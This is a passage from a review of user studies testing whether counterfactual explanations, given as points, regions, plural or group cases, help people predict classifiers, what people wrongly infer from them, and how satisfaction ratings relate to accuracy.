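These results give software designers a reason to make changes that people can recognise, such as rotor blades, but they don't show that such changes would help anyone predict the classifier, because nobody in the study made predictions. Like the exaggerated X-rays, a finished helicopter is a poor guide to where the boundary lies. A viewer can see at once why the classifier should accept it, but she can't tell whether one blade would have been enough.

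## One flipped case, several, or a whole region

Most of the experiments described so far gave people one counterfactual per input, which leaves most of the decision boundary unknown. If people learn the boundary from counterfactuals, they should predict the classifier better after seeing explanations that cover more of it. If they only learn facts about individual cases, extra information should help while the explanation is in view and do little afterwards. Several experiments varied how much people saw by giving them a range of values instead of one, several counterfactuals instead of one, or one target for a group of similar cases.

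### A range instead of a point

A region counterfactual gives a range for each feature, and the classifier assigns the other class to every input whose features all fall within their ranges. For the lender's rejected applicant, with an income of 45 and a debt of 20, the point counterfactual was an income of 60 with the same debt. A region counterfactual might be an income of 60 to 70 with a debt of 10 to 20. The lowest-scoring applicant in that region has an income of 60 and a debt of 20 and scores exactly 60, so the lender approves everyone in it. A reader can now predict approval for an applicant with an income of 65 and a debt of 15 without assuming that lower debt never hurts.

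VanNostrand and colleagues compared point and region counterfactuals in a study of 252 people recruited on Prolific. Their classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), approved or rejected loans using the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Participants saw either points or regions, presented as a table of numbers, as sentences or as marks on number lines. They then answered twelve questions, each about a different rejected application, with the explanation for that application still on the screen.

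| Kind of question (four of each) | What the participant does | With a region | With a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alteration | Picks which of two changes is more likely to get the application approved, or "neither" | Checks whether each new value falls in its range | Judges how close each new value is to the suggested one |
| Instance prediction | Sees a new applicant and rates how likely approval is, on a four-point scale | Checks whether all four values fall in their ranges | Judges how similar the new applicant is to the suggested one |
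| Feature sensitivity | Sees a changed application that the classifier has approved, and picks the feature for which a small change is most likely to lead to rejection | Looks for the value nearest the end of its range | Has no information about how far any value can move |

People shown regions answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, and people shown points answered 5.46. The difference of 3.8 questions (95% interval about 3.3 to 4.3) is roughly 1.8 standard deviations. That is about three times the counterfactual group's lead over no explanation in the SafeLimit experiment. The kind of counterfactual accounted for 47% of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for presentation style (partial η² = 0.47). The figure was 33% for alteration questions, 23% for prediction questions and 33% for sensitivity questions. Presentation style made no detectable difference to accuracy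 (p = .75), although people shown number lines finished in 6.0 minutes on average and people shown sentences took 8.2.

The point group did little better than guessing. Someone who answered at random would get about 4.3 questions right, if either "likely to be accepted" option counts as predicting approval. One reason is that VanNostrand and colleagues kept people from relying on common sense. They told participants to ignore their expectations about lending, paid a bonus for correct answers, and deliberately included counterintuitive explanations, such as a lower income and a larger loan leading to approval. Readers who can't assume which direction favors approval learn almost nothing from a single point about the values on either side of it. If the lender had behaved as people expect, the point group would probably have done better and the gap between the groups would have been smaller.

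Participants' descriptions of their methods fit this account. Of the 125 people given points, 45 wrote that they had judged whether the new values were close or similar to the suggested ones. Only 14 of the 127 people given regions reported relying on closeness, while another 59 described checking whether values fell within the ranges. When answering the sensitivity questions, 42 of the people given regions said they looked for "wiggle room".

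People can answer all three kinds of question largely by reading the region. This is clearest for the sensitivity questions, which VanNostrand and colleagues made by moving one value close to the end of its approved range. Even the prediction questions, which are a form of counterfactual simulation, mostly require comparing four numbers with four ranges. Each application appeared only once and came with its own explanation, so participants didn't need to remember anything from one question to the next. The result is strong evidence that people can use a region when given one, but the experiment did not test whether they learned how the classifier decides.

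The ends of a region's ranges also may not lie on the boundary. The lender's boundary slants, so a rectangle on the approved side can touch it only at a corner, and the rest of the rectangle's outline lies inside the approved area. The applicant at (61, 14), who scores 80, is more sensitive to debt than to income. Her income could fall by 10 thousand before the lender rejected her, but her debt could rise by only 6.7 thousand. A reader given the region above would think income was the more sensitive feature, because hers is only 1 thousand from the end of its range. A random forest's boundary consists of steps parallel to the axes, like the sides of a rectangle, so the ends of a region's ranges are more likely to lie on it.

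A reader learns nothing from the region about inputs outside it. A test of whether readers learn the boundary from regions would need to include approved inputs outside the region, such as the applicant at (50, 12). A reader who mistook the region for the whole approved area would wrongly predict that the classifier rejects her.

### Twenty-three ways to get a loan

Software can also show more of the boundary by giving several flipped cases for the same input. Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, tested this on one fictional loan applicant, a 26-year-old graphic designer named Swann whom a classifier had turned down. The classifier was again a random forest, with 20 features, and DiCE supplied 23 flipped cases, each with at most two changes. One group saw a single flipped case, a second saw the whole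 set laid out as cards, and a third saw the same cards with aids for comparing them, such as sorting and filtering buttons and a rating of how feasible each change was.

The analysis includes 109 of the 112 participants. They marked 14 statements as true or false, or answered "I don't know". One example, given in Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), is that the model would have predicted a good result if the loan had been ten months shorter. People who had seen several flipped cases scored higher than people who had seen one, and were more satisfied with the explanation. The evidence for the comparison aids was weaker, and in the paper it comes from participants' answers to open questions.

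The gain from several cases shows that 23 cards did not overwhelm people, which had been the researchers' main worry. But a statement about a shorter loan is easy to judge if one of the cards shortens the loan, while a person whose only card changes something else has to guess. Only people with several cards could answer the questions comparing cards, so the groups' tests were not identical. Every statement about the classifier's output concerned Swann's application, so the scores don't show whether anyone could have predicted its decision about another applicant.

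### Feeding aliens

People can guess a lending classifier's decisions from what they already know about lending, and an invented setting removes that prior knowledge. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) built a game in which the player chooses how many leaves of each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens. A model turns each feed into a growth rate, and the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, the player sees her last two feeds and, for each, a feed that would have produced a better result. People who saw these counterfactuals did better than people who saw no explanations.

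A second experiment in Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer's *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) compared two kinds of counterfactual. The closest ones changed the player's feed as little as possible. The "plausible" ones had to be feeds from the model's training data, so they usually differed more from the player's feed. The researchers expected the plausible ones to teach players more about the data. After checks for inattention, 74 of the 100 participants remained.

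| Measure | Closest (40 people) | Plausible (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the pack in round 11 | Larger by 0.69 standard deviations | – |
| Size of the pack in round 12 | Larger by 1.10 standard deviations | – |
| Relevant plants identified (guessing: 2.5 of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Irrelevant plants identified (guessing: 2.5 of 5) | 3.13 | 3.18 |

The closest counterfactuals worked better, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The hidden rule may explain why. In the data, growth depended on the number of leaves of plant 2, but only if the feed also contained one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Suppose a player gives three leaves of plant 2, none of plant 4 and two of plant 5. The smallest improvement may be to add a single leaf of plant 4, which shows the player what was missing. A feed from the training data might differ in four plants at once, and the player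 could not tell which difference mattered. Kuhl and colleagues offer other reasons, including the extra mental effort of comparing two very different feeds.

The advantage appeared only in the last two rounds, and the difference between the groups over the whole game was not significant (p = .112). The advantage may have appeared late partly because the growth rate multiplies the pack in every round, so small differences compound. A pack of 10 that grows by 10% a round reaches 31 after twelve rounds, and one that grows by 20% reaches 89. A large gap in round 12 can come from slightly better feeding throughout.

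Better play did not come with better knowledge of the rule. The groups did not differ significantly in identifying the relevant plants (p = .255), and the people with the closest counterfactuals did not do significantly better than guessing. Players could improve without knowing the rule by copying the feed shown on the feedback screen in the next round. They only had to find one good input to do well, whereas predicting a model requires knowing what it does with inputs that somebody else picks, including bad ones.

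In a later study, players did learn something they could state. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), an interview with Ulrike Kuhl, describes a comparison between counterfactuals that showed a better feed and counterfactuals that showed a worse one. People shown better feeds fed their aliens better and sorted the plants into relevant and irrelevant significantly more accurately. The content of a counterfactual can evidently affect what people learn about a model, although sorting plants tests whether they know which features matter, not where a boundary lies.

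### Guessing a price and guessing the AI

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared point counterfactuals with interval counterfactuals, which are the same thing as regions. They also asked people to predict the AI's output without an explanation in front of them. The AI estimated Dutch house prices from ten features, so it had no decision boundary. Each counterfactual instead showed changes that would lower the AI's estimate by €50,000. Each of the 236 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw no explanation, SHAP scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual.

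In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house, the AI's estimate and the explanation, and then guessed the true price. The table compares the size of their errors with those of the group without explanations, in standard deviations after a statistical transformation. A negative figure means smaller errors.

| Explanation | Difference in error from no explanation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance (SHAP) | −0.097 | .163 |
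| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | .079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | < .05 |

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals give people a better understanding of the model and are superior to the other explanations, but the table doesn't support the claim of superiority. Only intervals differ significantly from no explanation, but the gap between intervals and points is 0.04, with a standard error of probably about 0.07, judging by the published p-values. The paper reports no significant differences between the types of explanation. The intervals' advantage over no explanation probably has a p-value of about .02, just above the threshold of .017 that a strict correction for three comparisons would set.

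The claim about understanding has a different weakness. Participants guessed the true price of a house while looking at the AI's estimate, so they were not predicting the AI. A participant who copied the estimate every time would do well, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. Intervals may simply have persuaded people to follow it more. Consistent with this, when participants later chose whether to let the AI price a house or do it themselves, those who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations (p < .01), at least when all the features were visible. The researchers could check this by measuring how far each guess in the first part of the experiment was from the AI's estimate.

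The second 20 trials tested understanding more directly. Participants saw only the features of a house and guessed its true price and the AI's estimate. They saw that estimate and the explanation only after answering. No group was significantly better than any other at guessing the AI's estimate. Röber and colleagues describe the transfer of understanding as limited.

A difference as large as the one found in the first part could still have gone unnoticed, since chance alone could shift such a comparison by about 0.14 standard deviations either way. The task was also demanding, because participants completed a survey and 70 trials in about 25 minutes, which left roughly 20 seconds for each house with ten features.

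Intervals may also be a poor way to teach people about a model that outputs a number. Suppose the AI prices a house of 120 square metres at €400,000, and a point counterfactual shows that it would price the house at €350,000 if it were 100 square metres. A reader can work out a rate of €2,500 per square metre and apply it to other houses. From an interval of 85 to 95 square metres, she learns only that the AI would price the house at €350,000 or less anywhere in that range. An interval doesn't lose this kind of information for a classifier, because the output is the same throughout the region. The null result in the second part is therefore weaker evidence about regions for classifiers than it first appears.

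### One target for a group of cases

One explanation can also cover several similar cases. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* took this idea from dairy farmers, who often see several cows with similar readings and the same predicted illness. The software searches for one set of values that flips the prediction for as many of the group as possible, instead of giving each case its own flipped version.

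Three of the lender's rejected applicants, at (45, 20), (40, 22) and (50, 18), need incomes of 60, 63 and 57 to be approved. A group counterfactual would give all three the same figure, an income of 63, which would have been enough for each of them. One figure is easier to remember than three, but it hides the trade-off between income and debt. The three separate figures lie exactly on the boundary, so someone who compared them could notice that each extra 2 thousand of debt requires 3 thousand more income.

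The experiment had 207 participants and a classifier that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. In training, participants judged 40 people and saw the classifier's prediction and a counterfactual after each answer. The 40 people came in eight sets of five similar people. One group of participants saw a separate counterfactual target for each person, for example 50, 62 and 45 working hours a week for three people in the same set. Another group saw a shared target, such as 50 hours for all three. A third saw the shared target and a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. All participants then judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

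| Counterfactuals in training | Accuracy on new people | Improvement from training to test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate targets | 81.6% | 1.9 points |
| Shared target | 83.9% | 4.9 points |
| Shared target with hint | 83.2% | 3.4 points |

The kind of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .840 over both phases) or on improvement (p = .203). The researchers report a significant trend in test accuracy across the groups, in the order of the table (p = .013), and conclude that group counterfactuals bring modest but definite improvements. The averages do not follow that order, since the group with the hint scored lower than the group without it. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with a shared target than with separate targets, or about one question in 40, and chance could shift that difference by about 3 points either way. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would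 require about 270 people per group, and this experiment had about 70.

Participants improved by 3.4 points on average between training and test (p < .001). No group went without explanations, so the improvement may come from practice and from seeing 40 correct answers. Also, unlike the training questions, the test questions were selected at random and did not come in similar sets.

The choice of cases made it hard to learn much in any condition. The researchers used only people whom the classifier had labelled correctly, so someone who knew what kind of person earns over $50,000 could do well without learning anything about the classifier. Accuracy was already about 80% in training. They did choose cases close to the boundary, where the classifier was least certain, so the test was reasonable in that respect.

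They also checked whether shared targets worked better when members of a set happened to appear close together. Training accuracy was higher for sets with smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.69 in the group that saw the hint and −0.43 in the group with separate targets. With only eight sets, neither correlation is statistically significant. Because the pattern appeared in both groups, seeing similar people one after another may help regardless of the explanation.

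### When the explanation is gone

Only some of these designs had people predict a model's output for new inputs without an explanation in view. The table lists those designs, with the SafeLimit experiment for comparison.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLimit | Counterfactual, causal or no explanation | 40 new people | Counterfactuals 4.6 points better than none, over training and test together |
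| *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* | Separate or shared targets | 40 new people | No significant difference |
| Röber and colleagues | No explanation, SHAP, point or interval | The AI's price for 20 new houses, with the explanation shown after each answer | No significant difference |
| Kölmel and colleagues | Who controlled how the software generated counterfactuals | A few new points | No significant difference |

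The last row covers an experiment with 64 students by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. Letting participants choose which features the software could change did not improve their objective understanding. They averaged 7.4 out of 10, while people who had no such control and people whose settings the software varied at random both averaged 7.7.

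Another result from the same experiment, unrelated to control, is more encouraging. The features were named only with letters, so participants could not use common sense, and all ten inputs they explored belonged to the same class. Everything they learned about the other class must have come from counterfactuals. After half an hour of exploring, they classified roughly 70% to 80% of new points correctly. (The range is wide because the paper's count of questions does not match its averages.) People can therefore learn something general from counterfactuals alone. But these participants saw many counterfactuals, since even those without any control asked for about 31 sets of ten. The classification test had only two or three questions, and knowing which way each feature moved the output may have been enough to answer them.

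Earlier experiments in which people predicted new cases from memory had similar results. Neither Hase and Bansal's edit paths nor van der Waa and colleagues' insulin rules led to a significant gain, and SafeLimit's lead was no larger in the test than in training.

None of these experiments used regions to teach people a classifier and then took the regions away. The closest evidence comes from Rawshan and colleagues, who showed people decision trees, which, like regions, consist of thresholds. When the tree was hidden, people's accuracy on the wines fell by about 11 points. A region for four features has eight limits, which change with each applicant, so somebody who studied twelve regions would have to remember 96 numbers or find the pattern behind them. The large advantage of regions in VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment could easily shrink too if the regions were hidden.

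## What people wrongly infer, and how sure they feel

People who remember an explanation can still conclude more than it supports. Most of the experiments so far counted right answers, a measure that doesn't distinguish people who know they are guessing from people who are confidently wrong.

### A threshold that isn't there

In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Most readers would probably take £45,000 to be the lender's minimum income, and the explanation contains nothing to correct that impression.

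The rejected applicant in the running example, with an income of 45 and a debt of 20, reads that she would have got the loan with an income of 60. The table shows what happens if she assumes 60 is the threshold for everybody.

| New applicant | Score | Lender's output | Prediction from a threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 70, debt 25 | 65 | Approve | Approve |
| Income 50, debt 25 | 25 | Reject | Reject |
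| Income 55, debt 12 | 74 | Approve | Reject |
| Income 65, debt 30 | 40 | Reject | Approve |

The third row is the average applicant. The lender's minimum income is 60 only for applicants with a debt of 20. A careful reader who assumes that more income and less debt never hurt, and who knows that 60 was the lowest income that would have worked, can be sure only about the second applicant. If a test made her answer for all four, she would guess the other three and average 2.5 right. A reader who thinks the minimum is 60 for everybody would get 2. Their scores are close, but the reader with the false threshold has an answer for every applicant and no reason to feel unsure.

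A second flipped case, with an income of 45 and a debt of 10, would show her that an income of 60 isn't always required. But it could also lead her to wrongly infer that a debt of 10 is always low enough, when an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 10 scores only 10.

People may also assume that an explanation stays valid when other things change. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), an applicant assumes that the bank's counterfactual will still hold when she is two years older, which is wrong for the bank's model. Similarly, in the running example, if the applicant's debt grows from 20 to 24 while she works towards an income of 60, she will score 48 and the lender will reject her again. The paper proposes adding a card to each explanation that gives an interpretation valid for the particular model.

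### What an explanation leaves open

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, measured how often people infer more than an explanation tells them. The 200 participants, recruited in the UK through Prolific, saw models that classified a person's risk of a chronic disease as high or low from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements much as the lender does, and half saw explanations of a decision tree.

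Every participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and person. One was the model itself, shown as a formula or a tree. Another was a plot of how the prediction changes with two of the measurements. The third was a bar chart of feature importance for the whole model, and the fourth was a counterfactual, such as "low risk with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 30".

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For the counterfactual explanation, the second statement was that glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements for this person.

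| Explanation | Right about the settled statement | Right about the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

With counterfactuals, 61% of people gave a definite answer to a question that the explanation could not answer. This was still significantly fewer than with any of the other three. The comparison with the picture is especially fair because the open statement was the same for both. (The approximate figures follow from the published regression coefficients.)

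However, the counterfactual group's 39% is close to the 33% expected from choosing among the three answers at random. People in that group may also have chosen "cannot infer" because the explanation confused them, not because they saw its limits. Comparing how often they gave that answer to each of the two statements would help show which.

The 53% score on the settled statements may understate how well readers reasoned. One of these statements was that a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 would not have changed the result. This follows only if the counterfactual shown is the closest case to the original that changes the result. Xuan and colleagues generated their counterfactuals with a program that aims for realistic and achievable changes, which may not produce the closest case. A cautious reader could reasonably have answered "cannot infer" and received no credit.

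Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. It averaged 72 for settled statements and 67 for open ones, so people hardly noticed the difference. Those who wrongly gave a definite answer to the open statement were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer" when the explanation was feature importance (p < .001) or the model itself (p = .03), but not when it was a counterfactual or a picture. Some gap is expected, since unsure people are more likely to choose "cannot infer". On the settled statement about the counterfactual, however, those who were right were significantly more confident than those who were wrong.

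Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations so that each supplies information the other omits, such as feature importance and a counterfactual. They did not test this. The lender example supports the idea, because a reader who knows the lender's weights and one flipped case can work out the whole rule.

### From the model to the world

Readers can also mistake a fact about a model for a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive clothes and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual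 for each factor, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated how strongly they expected people with that feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. The group that saw counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than both other groups (p < .001), but its expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw only the prediction (p = .36). The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what causes a higher salary more than beliefs about what correlates with one. The exceptions were having an advanced degree and working in the right sector, which most people already believed could raise a salary.

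In a second experiment with 271 people, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. Without the note, counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations. With the note, people who had read counterfactuals gave weaker recommendations (p = .01), about as strong as those from people who had seen only the AI's prediction. Both of these groups still recommended the changes more strongly than people who had heard nothing about AI, so the note removed the effect of the counterfactuals but not that of the prediction.

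These p-values are probably too small. The effect size that Tešić and Hahn report for the first experiment, 0.03, matches their test statistic only if they counted each person's nine ratings as independent observations. The second experiment repeated the main finding, which makes it more believable, but the evidence for the note comes from one comparison between two groups of about 45 people. Neither experiment included a group that saw feature-importance scores, which might mislead people just as much.

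Someone who advises Tom to buy a plant is mistaken about salaries, but might still predict the AI system perfectly, since a plant would change its output. The mistake can also lead to wrong predictions if she then expects the system to respond to everything that raises a salary, including things it ignores. Celar and Byrne's participants made a similar mistake when they predicted what a sensible alcohol app would do instead of what the faulty one did.

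### Do counterfactuals give causal understanding?

Some philosophers of AI argue that counterfactual explanations provide causal understanding, meaning true beliefs about what caused the model's output. They rely on a definition of causation associated with James Woodward, in which one variable causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

A classifier's inputs fit this definition well. Raising the applicant's income to 60 with her debt fixed at 20 changes the lender's output, so her income caused the rejection. If a flipped case changes several features at once, we can treat them as a single variable, so that each is part of a cause. So every true counterfactual identifies at least one cause of the output.

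The argument also implies that the closest flipped case can leave out a feature that would flip the output only with a larger change. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that counts any change of race as very large. Its explanations would then never mention race, even if an applicant of a different race would have got the loan. Defenders of the argument therefore suggest also listing every feature and combination of features that could flip the output. A model with 20 features has more than a million combinations to check.

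Treating a group of changed features as one cause works only if every feature in the group is needed to flip the output. Suppose the software shows an approved applicant with an income of 60 and a different postcode, but the lender ignores postcodes. The two changes together flip the output, so by the definition the postcode is part of a cause, which is false. A search for the smallest change would normally leave the postcode alone, but methods that choose realistic cases often change extra features, as the "plausible" feeds did in Kuhl and colleagues' game. The definition should also require that undoing any one of the changes would undo the flip.

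The second premise is that knowing the causes amounts to understanding. A complete list of causes for the rejected applicant would include income and debt. Like the two flipped cases discussed earlier, this list also fits a lender that approves anybody with an income of at least 60 or a debt of at most 10, so it doesn't determine the decision on a new applicant. Similarly, contrastive rules taught van der Waa and colleagues' participants which factor had been decisive but didn't make them significantly better at predicting the advice. If understanding also requires correct inferences about similar cases, as some philosophers think, then prediction tests measure part of it, and a list of causes is not enough.

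The argument also depends on readers forming only true beliefs when given a true statement about causes. Results from Xuan and colleagues and from Tešić and Hahn are evidence against this.

*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) questions the philosophical basis more directly, arguing that these explanations differ substantially from the kinds that philosophers of science have proposed. It also notes that Wachter and colleagues went straight from an idea of Robert Nozick's in the philosophy of knowledge to their own definition. The explanations may still be useful, but theories of scientific explanation don't automatically justify them.

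### Feeling informed

Many experiments also asked people to rate their understanding or the quality of the explanations. If these ratings tracked simulation accuracy, researchers could skip the slower, more expensive prediction tests. The table compares ratings with accuracy in several experiments.

| Experiment | Comparison | Ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactual and causal sentences | Higher satisfaction and trust with counterfactuals | No significant difference |
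| Celar and Byrne | Counterfactual and causal sentences | Counterfactuals more helpful | No significant difference |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Contrastive rules and no explanation | Better felt understanding with rules | No significant difference in predicting the advice |
| Hong and Roth | With and without GPT-4's explanation | Much higher confidence with the explanation | No clear difference |
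| Cheng and colleagues | Feature scores and no explanation | No better felt understanding with scores | Better with scores on three simulation tasks |
| Bove, Lesot and colleagues | Several flipped cases and one | Higher satisfaction with several | Higher with several |

The most common pattern is that people prefer an explanation that has not clearly made them more accurate. Warren and colleagues worry that this could lead to misplaced trust, as users grow more confident in an app's advice without learning how it works. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, participants tended to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong.

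But in several of these entries, the accuracy result was only inconclusive. In the SafeLimit experiment, for example, the counterfactual group may have understood the app better than the causal group, so its higher ratings might have been justified. Group averages also can't show whether the people who feel best informed predict best.

In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the prediction. For single answers, the interval for the change in accuracy with each extra rating point ran from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points on movie reviews, and from −2.6 to +5.3 on income records. This is no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but a useful connection is still possible, since at the upper end a three-point difference in rating would go with a difference of about 15 percentage points in accuracy.

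The average ratings for each kind of explanation were no more reliable as a guide to how much that kind improved accuracy. On income records, LIME had the highest rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy, but the composite explanation had the second-highest rating (5.10) and the smallest gain. The decision-boundary path had the second-largest gain on income records but the fourth-highest rating (4.61), and it had the lowest rating on movie reviews (3.85).

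In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, the connection between ratings and accuracy depended on the type of statement people had to judge. When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, people were more accurate with the explanations they found easier to understand, and the two rankings matched exactly. When the explanation left the statement open, people did worst with the two explanations they found easiest. They rated counterfactuals lowest of the four for being "sufficiently detailed", but overinterpreted them least. People who feel that an explanation is missing something may be less inclined to infer the rest.

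### What makes a counterfactual satisfying

A counterfactual can satisfy people for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations, most about everyday matters such as earnings or health. They based the explanations on the output of real software and altered some to include good and bad examples. Participants rated each one for overall satisfaction and for seven qualities, such as whether the suggested change was realistic and whether they understood the wording.

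*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) examines which qualities of an explanation go with satisfaction, using answers from the 196 people who passed the quality checks. The table gives the expected change in satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 6, when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same.

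| Quality | What people rated | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the outcome | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes are realistic | +0.36 |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation is sufficient | +0.17 |
| Complexity | How complex the explanation is | +0.08 |
| Consistency | Whether its parts fit together | +0.07 |
| Fairness | Whether it avoids bias and sensitive features | +0.02 (not significant) |
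| Understandability | Whether the wording is clear | −0.07 |

Together, the seven ratings account for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, or 58% without trust and feasibility. All the explanations were worded fairly clearly, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 6, and ratings of the different qualities tended to rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The small negative effect of understandability therefore does not mean that people dislike clear wording.

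Part of the result comes from the wording of the questions. People rated satisfaction by judging whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". Anyone who thinks the suggested change is unrealistic or won't work should disagree with that statement, whatever the explanation shows about the model.

Whether someone can act on a counterfactual explanation hardly matters for prediction. An applicant who reads that she would have got the loan if she had been ten years younger can't change her age, but she learns that the lender uses it, which she may not have known. If she can pay off a debt more easily than she can earn more, she would probably rather hear that a debt of 10 would have been enough than that an income of 60 would have been. But both cases lie exactly on the lender's boundary, and she learns as much about it from one as from the other.

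The trust rating has a more serious problem. One scenario tells a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education and below-average earnings that she must get a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. The software had found a change that would flip a model's prediction, but the scenario presents it as a fact about earnings. People who believe it will give a high rating for trust, and so probably for satisfaction, even though they are confusing the model with the world, which is the mistake Tešić and Hahn tried to correct with their note.

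Domnich and colleagues also trained language models to predict the human ratings, so that developers could compare explanation methods without recruiting people. The best model classified up to 85% of ratings correctly on a three-level scale. Developers who chose explanations this way would favour changes that sound achievable and effective, but they would still have to test separately whether the explanations helped people predict the classifier's behaviour.
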